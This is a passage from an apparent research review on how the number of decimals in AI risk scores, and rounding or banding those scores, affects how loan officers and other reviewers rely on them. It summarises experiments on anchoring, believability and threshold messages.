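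The results favoured the first prediction. People generally followed advice more as its precision rose, although some increases in precision had no additional effect. The researchers found no inverted U. People who thought the advice was better also followed it more, and perceived quality statistically accounted for the effect of precision.

Schultze and Loschelder acknowledge that this last result can't prove a cause, because they didn't vary perceived quality themselves, but they argue that it rules out participants merely doing what they thought the researchers wanted. That seems too strong, because a participant who guessed the purpose of the study could have followed precise advice more and also rated it more highly.

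It isn't clear why precision didn't backfire. People may be less suspicious of an adviser than of an opponent, or precision may backfire only with professionals, whom the price experiments compared with amateurs. An experiment that gave the same advice to experienced reviewers and lay people could distinguish between these explanations.

Averaging can also produce a number more precise than any adviser gave. For example, the average of 70%, 73% and 77% is 73.33%, although each adviser gave a whole number. Bengelsdorf, Treffenstädt and Schulz-Hardt, in *Why Do We Follow Multiple Advisors' Advice More Than One Advisor's?*, are investigating whether precision affects how people respond to combined advice from several advisers. This matters for AI because many systems average the outputs of several models, which adds decimals that the models' accuracy doesn't justify.

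### From sellers to risk scores

Research on advice suggests that reviewers may follow precise scores more, while research on prices suggests that some experts may follow precise numbers less. The second result may not carry over to risk scores. Loschelder and colleagues expect precise prices to backfire only where people face a human counterpart and round numbers are more common than precise ones. They doubt that it would happen in share trading, where very precise prices are normal. Decimals are just as normal on many scoring screens, and an officer who sees them all day has little reason to find 73.28% pretentious.

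Applying the peak of 4.8 digits to percentages would also be a mistake, because the agents were probably reacting to how unusual a price looked in their trade. Nobody has measured the corresponding peak for risk scores. A score of 73.28% has four digits, which would put it on the rising part of the agents' curve, but a statistician who knows how uncertain the model is may find even one decimal excessive.

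A supplier of scoring software normally gains nothing from calling a particular applicant risky, so an officer has less reason to distrust a risk score than a buyer has to distrust a seller's claim. If Zhang and Schwarz are right that distrust removes the effect of precision, precise numbers could persuade officers more than they persuade buyers. But officers who have seen the system make serious mistakes might distrust it and ignore its decimals, as participants ignored the exact promise of a dishonest power company.

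Many systems display reasons beside a score, such as the applicant's income and repayment history. Like the car seller's list of corrections, these reasons could make an expert accept precision that would otherwise look absurd. The danger is greatest if weak reasons work as well as good ones, a question Loschelder and colleagues leave for future research. For example, "based on 400,000 past loans" seems to justify two decimals, but far fewer of those loans may match the applicant's case.

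The price experiments also can't show that anyone made a mistake, because there is no correct maximum price for a house. A buyer who offers more after seeing a precise figure has been influenced by it, but not necessarily misled. With a risk score, researchers can check for mistakes by comparing the final estimates with what happened to groups of similar applicants.

Finally, the competence account applies only if a reviewer can attribute competence to someone. A seller who asks for €27,830 has chosen that precision, whereas a scoring program prints as many digits as its settings specify. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, argued that precision affects people only when it seems "warranted and useful for the task at hand", and found no effect when a computer program supplied the number. An officer may still credit the developers, the bank or the program itself with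 knowing the applicant's risk to two decimals.

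## Experiments with precise numbers that come from computers

Only a few experiments have tested how people react to precise numbers from a computer, and their results conflict. In one, precision made no detectable difference when a program supplied the number. Other studies found that precise information made people trust an AI more, but that decimals made the results of an online health calculator slightly less believable.

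### The same price from a shop and from a program

In their 2013 paper, Zhang and Schwarz adapted a task from *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*. They asked 112 Americans, recruited online, to estimate what retailers pay for a DVD drive. Half of the participants read the drive's price at a major retailer, which was either $30 or $29.75. The others chose three online retailers from a list of five and saw a message that the computer was fetching prices and calculating. After a few seconds, the screen showed their average price, again either $30 or $29.75.

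| Source of the price | Estimated cost, after $30 | Estimated cost, after $29.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.2 below the price | $4.7 below the price |
| Computer program | $7.6 below the price | $8.1 below the price |

People adjusted $3.5 less for a precise price than for an imprecise one when the price came from the retailer, but $0.5 more when it came from the program. A test of whether the effect of precision depended on the source gave F(1,107) = 4.5. If the effect did not depend on the source, fewer than one experiment in 25 would produce a result this large.

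The $0.5 difference for the program is also uncertain. The estimates had standard deviations of $5.1 after the round price and $5.4 after the precise one. If the researchers divided the participants equally, each group had 28 people, and the standard error of the difference is

√(5.1²/28 + 5.4²/28) ≈ 1.40

The 95% interval runs from a $3.3 larger adjustment after the precise price to a $2.3 smaller one. This rules out an effect as large as the retailer's $3.5, but not one about two thirds that size.

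This experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. In the much larger house-price experiment by Leib and colleagues, a precise asking price reduced the gap between price and offer by about a fifth. The same proportional reduction here would be about $1.5, well inside the interval. Zhang and Schwarz would have needed about 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The two versions differed in how the price was reached as well as in its source. A shop that asks $29.75 has chosen that price, perhaps because its costs leave little room to go lower, whereas an average of three prices can end in odd cents simply because of the arithmetic. Participants may therefore have ignored the 75 cents because the figure was an average, whether a machine or a person had worked it out. Separating the effect of averaging from the effect of the machine would have required showing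 some participants an average calculated by a person.

An AI risk score also comes from a calculation, so people who discount decimals produced by arithmetic would presumably discount the score's decimals too. But the program in the experiment only passed on prices that shops had set. An AI score is the system's own estimate, so people could take two decimals as a sign of how much the system knows.

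### When the decimal is relevant to the task

Zhang and Schwarz also predicted that precision would matter only if fine distinctions were useful for the judgement. They told 104 people, mostly students, that the basketball player LeBron James ranked fifth in the league for shooting percentage (the share of shots that go in), with a figure of either 50% or 50.2%. Participants then estimated the percentage for another player, ranked either 8th or 108th. The researchers excluded nine people whose answers were extreme or suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

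| Player to estimate | Estimate after 50% | Estimate after 50.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked 8th | 41.0% | 47.3% |
| Ranked 108th | 32.0% | 27.9% |

Estimates for the player ranked just below James were closer to James's figure when it included a decimal. Estimates for the distant player were further from his figure when it included a decimal, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that relevance changed the effect of precision was fairly strong (p = 0.01).

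In a follow-up with 70 students, participants who knew nothing about James's figure estimated 42% for the player ranked 108th. Those who read 50% estimated 34.0%, and those who read 50.2% estimated 32.5%. James's figure therefore influenced people's estimates, but its decimal made no detectable difference. With equal groups of about 23 people, the interval for the decimal's effect extends from roughly 8 points further from James's figure to 5 points closer, so this result also does not rule out a moderate effect.

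These experiments are more like risk scoring than the DVD drive example, because they added a decimal to a percentage. If relevance works the same way for loans, 73.28% would have little more influence than 73% on an officer who refuses everyone above 50%. The decimals could matter more when the cutoff is 73% or the next applicant has 73.31%, though the data seldom support such fine distinctions.

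They also complicate the idea that people ignore precision in calculated numbers, because a shooting percentage is calculated and its decimal still affected the estimates. Zhang and Schwarz treat the percentage as coming from a human communicator, presumably because somebody chose to tell participants 50.2%. It's less clear who is communicating a score on a bank's screen, since the program calculates it but somebody at the bank or the supplier decided how to show it.

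### Precise information from an AI

*When do you trust AI?* (2021) suggests that precision influences people even when it comes from a machine. In five studies, Kim, Giroux and Lee compared how consumers responded to precise and imprecise information from AI. Precise information led to better evaluations and stronger intentions to act.

In three of the studies, a mediation analysis linked the effect to trust. As with the competence ratings in the price experiments, this doesn't prove that trust caused it.

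The effect of precision also varied with the accuracy of the AI's information in one study and with the objective quality of the recommended products in another. Consumers' response to precision therefore seems to depend on what else they know. This is somewhat reassuring for organisations that give reviewers good information about a system's performance, but less so where reviewers see only the score, or where the system is accurate on average but wrong about the case they are reviewing.

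Kim and colleagues studied marketing, where precision can change someone's choice without causing a mistake. A person who is more willing to buy a recommended camera may be happy with it. People's evaluations and intentions therefore can't show over-reliance. A bank also can't infer from the consistent direction of the results how much a decimal would influence its officers.

The type of purchase may also matter. *To be precise (imprecise) in utilitarian (hedonic) contexts* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) examined AI recommendations for products bought for usefulness or for pleasure. As the title indicates, the paper associates precise numbers with useful products and imprecise numbers with pleasurable ones. A loan decision is closer to a purchase made for usefulness, although a loan officer is not buying a product.

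### Cancer risks with up to three decimals

Online health calculators have long varied in how many digits they show. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes two that estimated a 55-year-old woman's ten-year risk of breast cancer, one at 2.1% and the other at 5.05399%.

To test the effect of decimal places, the researchers built two mock calculators for the lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The 3,422 participants were Americans aged 30 to 70, broadly representative of the country in age, sex and race. They imagined visiting the site and answered questions about real risk factors, but the calculator ignored their answers and randomly assigned each person a risk of about 2%. One group saw 2%, 2.1%, 2.13% or 2.133%, and the other saw 2%, 1.9%, 1.87% or 1.867%. Because the figures rose with precision in one group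 and fell in the other, the researchers could separate the effect of extra digits from that of a slightly higher or lower risk.

Participants rated from 1 to 6 how believable the number was and used a slider, scored from 0 to 1, to show how large the risk felt. They then used the second calculator, which gave a risk with a different number of decimal places. After an unrelated survey that took a median of 9.6 minutes, they tried to recall both figures.

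| Decimals | Average believability | Rated highly believable | How large the risk felt | Recalled exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 52% | 0.21 | 93% |
| One | 4.24 | 45% | 0.24 | 83% |
| Two | 4.21 | 45% | 0.23 | 70% |
| Three | 4.19 | 42% | 0.26 | 43% |

People found the whole number the most believable, but the effect was very small. The number of decimals accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in believability, and the whole number scored about an eighth of a standard deviation higher than the number with three decimals. The 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, is 0.04 to 0.28 points. This is good evidence that adding three decimals to a risk of this size doesn't make it more believable to the public.

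The risk also felt larger with decimals than without. Three decimals raised the average slider position by 5% of the scale. However, the increase was not steady, and the difference between no decimals and two was not significant. One sentence in the paper's discussion states this result backwards, but the averages and the abstract both support the direction given here.

Witteman and colleagues suggest that seeing more digits gives people a stronger sense of quantity. The effect was about as small as the one on believability. It was also similar in size to the effect of the number of questions the website asked. The risk felt slightly smaller to people who had answered 17 questions than to those who had answered 11.

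The effect of precision on felt risk did not differ reliably between the rising and falling figures, so there is no clear sign that people dropped the digits after the decimal point, as research on prices suggests some shoppers do. If they had, 1.87% would have felt like 1%, and 2.13% would have felt like 2%.

Few people remembered 2.133% exactly. The researchers also measured approximate recall, which counted any answer within 50% of the original number, or from about 1% to 3% in this case. Decimals lowered the odds of approximate recall by between 30% and 39%. Because almost everyone succeeded, the success rate fell from 96% without decimals to 94% or 95% with them.

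Participants also compared the two risks they had received. Most saw no difference, and 80% found both equally believable while 69% found both equally scientific. More people chose the number with more decimals than the one with fewer as the more scientific (20% against 11%), precise (25% against 13%) and accurate (17% against 13%). But slightly more people found the number with fewer decimals more believable (11% against 9%).

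People who rated a single number didn't find it more accurate, precise or scientific when it had more decimals. People had that impression only when they saw two levels of precision side by side, and even then only a minority did. This matters for the competence account, the idea that precision makes a source seem knowledgeable. Decimals may impress a bank comparing two suppliers' software more than a reviewer who always sees scores with two decimals.

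The results have clear limits for AI review. The participants were lay people who imagined receiving a risk estimate for themselves, and they had no decision to make. All the risks were close to 2%, where the first decimal can change the figure by 5% of its value, compared with less than half a percent for the first decimal of 73.3%. In significant digits, going from 2% to 2.133% is more like going from 70% to 73.28% than from 73% to 73.28%. The effects were about the same whether people were good or bad with numbers, so skill with arithmetic alone may not change how reviewers react.

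### Remembering and calculating with precise numbers

Decimals could make a score harder to use even if they made no difference to trust. The best evidence comes from *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022). The experiment used numbers from news stories, so it is about how people handle digits regardless of who supplies them.

The researchers showed 1,047 people three short extracts from news articles, each with two highlighted numbers. One group read, for example, that a university system had offered places to 28,752 transfer students out of 41,282 applicants. The other group read 30,000 out of 40,000. Nobody told the participants that they would need the numbers later.

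Participants first tried to recall all six numbers, then estimated a new figure from each story, such as the percentage of applicants who received an offer. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the value based on the precise numbers. This put the people who had read round numbers at a disadvantage, because the researchers marked their answers against figures they had never seen.

| | Precise numbers | Round numbers |
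|---|---|---|
| Recalled within 10% | 49% | 68% |
| Estimated within 10% | 27% | 60% |

In the university example, dividing the rounded numbers, 30,000 by 40,000, gives 75%, while the precise numbers give 69.65%. Rounding therefore put the second group's answer off by more than five percentage points even if they remembered everything and calculated correctly. But the errors in memory and arithmetic were often much larger. Many of the worst came from misremembering how many digits a number had, such as recalling 40,108 as 4,000 or 400,000.

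The people who had read precise numbers also had more trouble with the calculations. They were 40 to 55 percentage points less likely to give an estimate that matched the numbers they had just recalled. They took slightly longer on the recall tasks too, with a median of 70 seconds compared with 62 for the other group.

Nguyen and colleagues had adjusted the numbers in the articles so that rounding never changed them, or the answers based on them, by more than 10%. That was a fair way to test whether simplicity could make up for a small loss of information, but the result doesn't show that rounding to one digit is generally safe. Rounding 14,600 to 10,000, for instance, would change it by nearly a third.

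A loan officer would gain less from rounding, because the score stays on the screen and rounding 73.28% to 73% removes only two digits instead of four or five. Rounding could still help when the officer compares the score with an earlier file, explains it over the phone or uses it in a calculation. For a €20,000 loan, multiplying by 73% gives €14,600, and using 73.28% gives €14,656. The standard error of 2.2 points in the bank's 400 matching cases equals about €440 on this loan, so the €56 difference is mostly meaningless and doesn't justify the extra effort.

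People who recall and calculate with numbers better don't necessarily judge better whether a number is right, and the experiment treated all the precise numbers in the articles as correct. An officer who clearly remembers a wrong score could also follow it more closely. The experiment therefore supports rounding for ease of use, but it doesn't show that rounding reduces anchoring.

### Why the results might differ

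People may react differently to a precise number depending on whether they think someone intended the precision. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which people asked for the time tended to round it to the nearest five or fifteen minutes, even when they wore a digital watch. Someone who answers "2:43" has departed from this habit and may seem to have a reason, unlike a program that prints the same time.

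Other evidence suggests that people see less intention behind a machine's behaviour. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, part of an online book that summarises consumer research, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2021) found that consumers reacted better to a worse-than-expected offer if it came from an AI, and to a better-than-expected offer if it came from a person, because they thought the AI had weaker intentions. Making an AI seem more human may strengthen the intentions people see in it, which could also make its decimals more persuasive.

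This could explain why precision mattered in the AI studies but not in the experiment with the price-fetching program. A system that recommends a product appears to have an aim, whereas a program that averages prices only follows an instruction. Kim and colleagues did not confirm this explanation, because they did not vary the apparent intention behind a number.

In its design guidance, Microsoft advises designers to match the precision of displayed numbers to the system's performance, to convey that the system may make mistakes. That can work only if users notice the precision and take it as a sign of how accurate the system is. A bank could tell officers that it shows whole percentages because the model is no more accurate than that. Otherwise, officers might see the rounding as a layout choice.

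Conversational AI may seem more like a human speaker than a price-fetching program does. A chatbot that writes "I'm 73% sure" states its confidence as a person would, so readers may expect it to follow the same conversational rules. Dai and Wang found that language models mostly give multiples of five, so 73% would also stand out.

Today's chatbots can't explain the results of Kim and colleagues, though, because their paper appeared about eighteen months before ChatGPT. There is also little reason to assume that people trust a chatbot much more when it sounds exact. In the student thesis *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su had 227 American adults read a conversation in which a chatbot gave advice about account security or face masks. The precise version gave numbered steps in a businesslike tone, and the supportive version gave the same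 advice with more sympathy. The precise style had only limited effects on cognitive trust, which is confidence in an adviser's competence and reliability. Su varied the wording, so the thesis doesn't show how people would respond to more digits.

What the number measures could matter more than how modern the computer is. Anyone can check that a shop charges $29.75, but nobody can check whether a person's lifetime risk of kidney cancer is 2.133%, because that person will either develop the disease or not. Decimals may look natural on something people can count or measure but out of place on a forecast about one person.

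With measurements, people can instead distrust round numbers. Nguyen and colleagues describe an expedition that measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet and reported 29,002 so that nobody would think it had rounded the figure. By this reasoning, an officer might distrust a risk score of 70% if they regard it as a measurement, or 73.28% if they regard it as a forecast.

This may help reconcile the calculator results with those on AI recommendations, since they concern very different quantities. It can't explain the results for the DVD drive, where people reacted differently to the same prices depending on the source.

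The studies also measured different reactions. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, distinguishes trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. People could find 2.133% slightly less believable than 2% and still stay closer to the precise number in their own estimates. In the photo experiment by Li and colleagues, groups that reported similar trust in an AI adopted its advice at very different rates. The believability ratings therefore don't show that reviewers would follow whole numbers more than precise ones.

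Two reactions to precision might also partly cancel out. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, which is about encouraging people to take the stairs, describes reasons why either precise or round numbers might work better in health messages. A figure such as 81.27% may suggest confidence, while 80.00% is easier to process and therefore more likeable. If both are true, the overall effect would depend on whether the detail impresses a particular reader more than the effort puts them off.

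The results for the price-fetching program and for AI recommendations may not conflict, because the interval for the program includes moderate effects in the same direction. The DVD drive results better support the conclusion that precision mattered less when it came from the program than when it came from the shop. Explanations based on apparent intention or the type of quantity are plausible, but they aren't yet needed to explain the evidence.

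### No direct test of digits in an AI score

No published experiment appears to have changed only the number of digits in an AI score and measured how often people followed it when it was wrong. Fregosi and colleagues measured how people relied on an AI that indicated its confidence, but they varied how well that confidence matched the AI's accuracy, not the number of digits. In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri study how the precision of algorithmic advice affects immediate performance and the skills people build for making a series of decisions, but not the effect of adding decimals to a score.

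A direct test would compare responses to risk scores of 73% and 73.28%, since comparing 73.28% with 70% would also change the size of the risk. To test whether apparent intention matters, researchers could tell some reviewers that the software always prints two decimals, and others that its developers chose the number of digits to match the model's accuracy. If intention matters, the decimals should increase reliance on the score more in the second group. If they also increase reliance in the first group, ordinary scoring software could have the same effect.

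The test would also need scores above and below the reviewers' first estimates, because decimals could make a risk feel larger without making the score more persuasive. Suppose a reviewer first estimates 90% and then sees a score of 73.28%. If the decimals increase reliance on the score, the reviewer's final estimate should be lower than it would be after seeing 73%. If they only make the risk feel larger, it should be higher. For a reviewer who first estimates 40%, both effects would raise the final estimate, so the researchers could not tell them apart.

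The two effects are harder to separate with confidence scores. If 91.28% feels larger than 91%, a moderator may think the classifier is more certain and accept its answer more readily. Decimals could then increase over-reliance even if the moderator didn't see them as a sign of competence.

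## Rounding scores and grouping them into bands

A bank that worries about false precision can show its officers less detailed scores. It can drop the decimals, round to the nearest ten, sort applicants into a few bands or report only whether a score passes a threshold. These are all forms of coarsening, which replaces exact scores with fewer possible messages. They remove such different amounts of information that we can learn little about one from evidence about another.

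### How much each display removes

The table shows what an officer would see for a score of 73.28%.

| Display | What the officer sees | Scores that give the same message | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decimals | 73.28% | 73.275% to 73.285% | 10,001 |
| Light rounding | 73% | 72.5% to 73.5% | 101 |
| Coarse rounding | 70% | 65% to 75% | 11 |
| Three equal bands | Top band | 66.7% to 100% | 3 |
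| Threshold at 50% | "Above 50%" | 50% to 100% | 2 |

By the w²/12 formula, splitting the scale in half loses 25 times as much accuracy as rounding to the nearest ten and 2,500 times as much as rounding to whole percentages. Light rounding removes almost no information that an officer could use. If it improves decisions, the reason must be how people react to digits. For instance, decimals may impress them or be hard to remember.

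A threshold message could improve an officer's decisions even if the number of decimal places had no effect on them, because the message changes what the officer knows and suggests what to do. Coarse rounding can hide which side of the bank's cutoff an applicant is on.

A coarse score can also look precise. A bank that groups scores into three bands could show everyone in the top band that band's average score, say 82.4%. The decimal would suggest a fine measurement, even though the software could display only three different values.

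### How a vaguer message can lead to a better decision

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, proposed using thresholds to correct mistakes in how people combine an AI's score with their own judgement. Suppose the score is now the chance that an applicant will repay, and the bank wants to approve anyone with a chance of at least 50%. An officer who always averages their own estimate with the AI's score reads the file and puts the chance at 40%. The AI's score is 56% and already reflects everything the officer knows, so approval is the right decision.

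| Display | Number the officer uses | Average with 40% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 56% | 48% | Deny |
| 60% (nearest ten) | 60% | 50% | Borderline |
| "Above 50%" | 75% | 57.5% | Approve |

The officer reads "above 50%" as 75%, the middle of the range from 50% to 100%. The message groups the applicant with people who scored 90% or more, which makes a weak recommendation look stronger. Rounding to the nearest ten helps here only by luck, because a score of 54% would appear as 50% and the average would be 45%.

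Replacing a score with the message "above 50%" can also lead to a worse decision. An officer whose initial estimate is 20% raises it to 55% after seeing a score of 90%, and approves the applicant. If the same officer sees only "above 50%", the estimate rises to 47.5%, and the officer turns down an excellent applicant.

Which effect is larger depends on how far officers' estimates tend to be from the AI's scores. If an officer's estimate is always within 25 points of the score, the officer who sees the threshold message always makes the decision the score supports. If officers' estimates are unrelated to the scores, and both are spread evenly over the scale, officers get 67% of cases right with exact scores but only 63% with the message. Following the AI would get 75% right. The message therefore works best for officers whose estimates are broadly in line with the AI's scores but who hesitate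 over middling scores.

Real people may not read "above 50%" as 75%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) analysed 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after people saw an AI's recommendation. It found a better fit for models in which people treat the recommendation as qualitative information and move towards beliefs consistent with it. An officer who reacts this way might go from 40% to just over 50% and approve, or stop at 45% and still refuse.

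Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the exact score is best if officers combine information perfectly. If they don't, and the software somehow had an officer's own estimate in each case, reporting only whether the score reached a suitable threshold would always do better. This holds whether officers trust the AI too much or too little. Suppose the evidence in a file justifies approval only if the score is at least 70%, but an officer who would otherwise refuse approves at 60%. An exact score of 65% would then lead to a wrong approval. If the software reports only whether the score is at least 70%, the officer sees "below 70%" and refuses.

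In practice, the software has no information about what the officer thinks. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single threshold is then roughly the score at which someone who knew only the score would switch from refusing to approving. The approximation is good if a small change in the threshold would barely affect who follows the message, and if the cases in which officers follow it are similar to the rest.

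### When the officer knows something the AI does not

The same message can mislead an officer who has real private evidence. Suppose half of all applicants repay, but the officer puts this applicant's chance at 40% because the employer said by phone that the applicant's job might end soon. The AI has no record of the call.

The evidence is easiest to combine as odds, the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. The call lowers the chance of repayment from 50% to 40%, so it multiplies the odds by two thirds. If the call and the AI's data are independent evidence, a perfectly rational officer multiplies the odds from the AI's score by the same factor.

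| What the officer sees | Odds after the call | Chance of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 56/44 × 2/3 ≈ 0.85 | 46% | Deny |
| 95% | 95/5 × 2/3 ≈ 12.7 | 93% | Approve |
| "Above 50%", read as 75% | 75/25 × 2/3 = 2 | 67% | Approve |

The officer makes the right decision about both applicants when given exact scores. Given the threshold message instead, the officer reasons correctly but approves both, although the first is more likely to default than to repay. The call should change the decision for every applicant who scores between 50% and 60%, but the officer can't tell from the message which applicants those are.

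*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) gives a general condition under which coarsening can achieve the best possible outcome for people who update their beliefs in a biased way. The categories must be "safe", meaning that people take the right action despite their bias, and "lossless", meaning that they keep the full value of the information.

An officer without private evidence loses no useful information by seeing only "above 50%", because only the applicant's side of the cutoff matters. This band is safe as long as the officer's own estimate is between 25% and 75%. After the phone call, the officer needs to know whether the score is above 60%, which the band doesn't show.

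Braghieri also shows that biased updating is hardest to correct this way in decisions where information is most valuable. Coarsening may therefore help least where a bank or hospital gains most from accurate scores.

### The experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their threshold in late 2024 with 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States, who averaged 12 years' experience. Each participant judged 60 real applications from the lender Home Credit. They saw the loan amount, the yearly payment, the applicant's age, income and months in the current job, and three outside credit scores. After ten practice cases without AI, they judged ten cases in each of five conditions, in random order, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

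The AI had learned from about 300,000 past applicants. If one applicant had repaid and another had not, it gave the first a higher score 79% of the time. The researchers told participants how the AI worked, how accurate it was and what share of applicants repaid.

| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Exact score from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
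| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI 82% of the time. Experienced specialists working alone did barely better than approving everyone, and seeing the exact score didn't reliably improve their accuracy. With the threshold at 50, which is the recommended choice under the theory when both kinds of error are equally bad, they were right 4 percentage points more often than with the exact score. They also decided about 7% faster with the threshold, taking 42.6 seconds per application.

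The poor results at 30 and 70 suggest that simplicity alone didn't produce the gain. With the threshold at 70, an applicant who scored 60 appeared as "below 70", which steered specialists towards refusing someone the AI expected to repay. Specialists might not choose the best threshold themselves, since many picked a figure above 50 when the researchers asked which they would prefer.

The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 7.3 points. The estimate falls to 2.9 points after adjusting for differences between the applications. Among the 96 specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted gain is 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Before the experiment, Hoong and Dreyfuss registered a plan to recruit 300 people (*Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, 2024).

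The main limit on generalizing the result is that the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. The AI had all the information on their screens and more, so their judgement could only lead them away from the best available estimate. A real loan officer may have spoken to the applicant or the employer. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have private information.

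The experiment also can't show whether a bank should drop the decimals from its scores. The exact score was a number from 0 to 100, and the experiment didn't compare 73.28 with 73, or 73 with 70. No condition showed the exact score together with the words "above 50", so the specialists may have done better because they were told what to do, rather than because they didn't see the number.

A much larger experiment has varied the displayed precision of an AI's predictions of parcel delivery times. Han, Li and Yi (2026), in *AI Predictions, Strategic Disclosure, and Optimal Coarse Bracketing*, planned to cover about a million shipments on a Chinese logistics platform. Customers see the predicted time to within a day, six hours, one hour or thirty minutes, chosen at random. The study's registration, last updated in September 2026, gives no results. The experiment measures customers' satisfaction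 and how often they check on a parcel, so even clear results would be weak evidence about reviewers who have to decide whether a prediction is right.

### Whether the threshold reduced reliance on wrong scores

Dreyfuss and Hoong don't report how often specialists followed the AI when it was wrong, but their breakdown of correct and incorrect decisions by AI score gives a partial answer. The table below converts it into approval rates. For the two AI displays, the rates cover the roughly four fifths of decisions in which specialists gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's.

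| Applicants | No AI | Exact score | Above or below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0–33, defaulted | 19% approved | 13% approved | 9% approved |
| Scored 34–66, repaid | 67% approved | 58% approved | 73% approved |
| Scored 34–66, defaulted | 47% approved | 43% approved | 43% approved |
| Scored 67–100, repaid | 78% approved | 87% approved | 87% approved |
| Scored 67–100, defaulted | 74% approved | 88% approved | 81% approved |

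No applicant in the lowest group repaid, so a low score was never wrong. The AI's clearest mistakes were scores of 67 or more for applicants who then defaulted. Specialists approved 74% of these applicants without AI, 88% after seeing the exact score and 81% after seeing the threshold message. Both displays seem to have led specialists to approve some bad loans they would otherwise have refused, though the threshold message perhaps led to fewer. But only about one in seven applicants with such high scores defaulted, so the difference between the two displays is based on few cases and may be due to chance.

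Most of the improvement came from the middle group. With the threshold message, specialists approved far more of the applicants who went on to repay, but no more of those who defaulted. We would expect this from the worked example, because people who give their own view too much weight will often reject applicants with middling scores.

A general willingness to approve does not fully explain the improvement in the middle group. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations can also make people readier to say yes, even when their overall performance stays the same. A bank that tests a new display should count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide such a shift.

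The gain in the loan experiment therefore seems to come mainly from correcting under-reliance. Dreyfuss and Hoong go further, saying that there was no room for automation bias because following the AI every time would have given the best results overall. That is true of overall reliance, but specialists could still accept a wrong score in a case they would have judged correctly alone.

A separate test supports the under-reliance explanation. Specialists estimated the chance that a bicycle was defective after a human inspector had called it defective, and again after an AI had. The inspector and the AI were each right 75% of the time. The threshold message beat the exact score by 4.4 points among the 113 specialists who gave the AI relatively little weight in this test. Among the other 36, the exact score did better by 2.7 points, though that could be chance. A bank whose officers already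 defer to its software too readily shouldn't expect the same benefit from a threshold at 50.

### Why exact predictions worked for fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached the opposite conclusion about exact scores. In their online experiment, participants judged whether statements were true or false with help from the language model GPT-4o's predictions. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to have people decide the other cases after seeing its full prediction. Showing the full prediction was still best if people had to decide every case.

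To find the best policy, the researchers measured V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a prediction of x. The shape of this curve determines whether combining two predictions into one message helps. It can help, for example, when the loan officer who always starts at 40% refuses applicants who score below 60% and approves the rest.

| Score | Decision | Chance of being right |
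|---|---|---|
| 56% | Deny | 44% |
| 94% | Approve | 94% |
| Both shown as 75% | Approve | 75% |

The officer is right in 69% of these cases on average with exact scores, and in 75% with the combined message. The gain is possible because the officer's accuracy drops for scores just above 50%. If an accuracy curve is convex, accuracy at the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their two accuracies, so combining them can't help. Agarwal and colleagues found that the fact-checkers' curve was convex.

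They then tested five policies in a second stage, and each policy's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the accuracy predicted from the curve. One was a "stoplight" policy with only three possible messages, each shown as a probability to avoid effects of wording or colour. On this task, people did about as well with three messages as with the full prediction, and significantly worse with no AI help.

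The fact-checkers, like the loan specialists, gave the AI too little weight. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute almost all of this to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information. The fact-checkers responded about as strongly as they should have to the AI's predictions, but too strongly to their own impressions. If loan officers are also overconfident, changing how the score looks wouldn't fix that, although a threshold might partly compensate for it.

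Both studies therefore found under-reliance, but only one found that coarsening helped. The most important difference is probably that the fact-checkers, unlike the loan specialists, had information of their own to add. In their study, the best combination of people and AI did significantly better than the AI alone. The fact-checkers sometimes had good reason to depart from the AI's answer, like the officer who had phoned the employer, so a message that steered them towards it could help them less.

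It could also matter that the fact-checkers were not professionals and that their coarse messages were numbers, while the loan specialists read a sentence beginning with "Yes" or "No". Dreyfuss and Hoong object that the method of Agarwal and colleagues assumes a message affects people only through the average prediction behind it. This assumption can fail when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. The second stage suggests that the assumption works well enough for fact-checking, but gives no evidence that it would work for loans.

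People's advantage over the AI may also shrink. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still leave some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide them all. In more and more tasks, reviewers could, like the loan specialists, have little to add to the AI's estimate. The case for a threshold message would then be stronger wherever a person still has to make the decision.

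### What happens at the edges of bands

Dreyfuss and Hoong cite the six-point risk scores that American judges see before a trial as an example of coarsening already in use. Because the Public Safety Assessment has only six levels, a small difference in risk can look large when it crosses the boundary between two levels, and judges can miss a large difference when both defendants fall in the same level.

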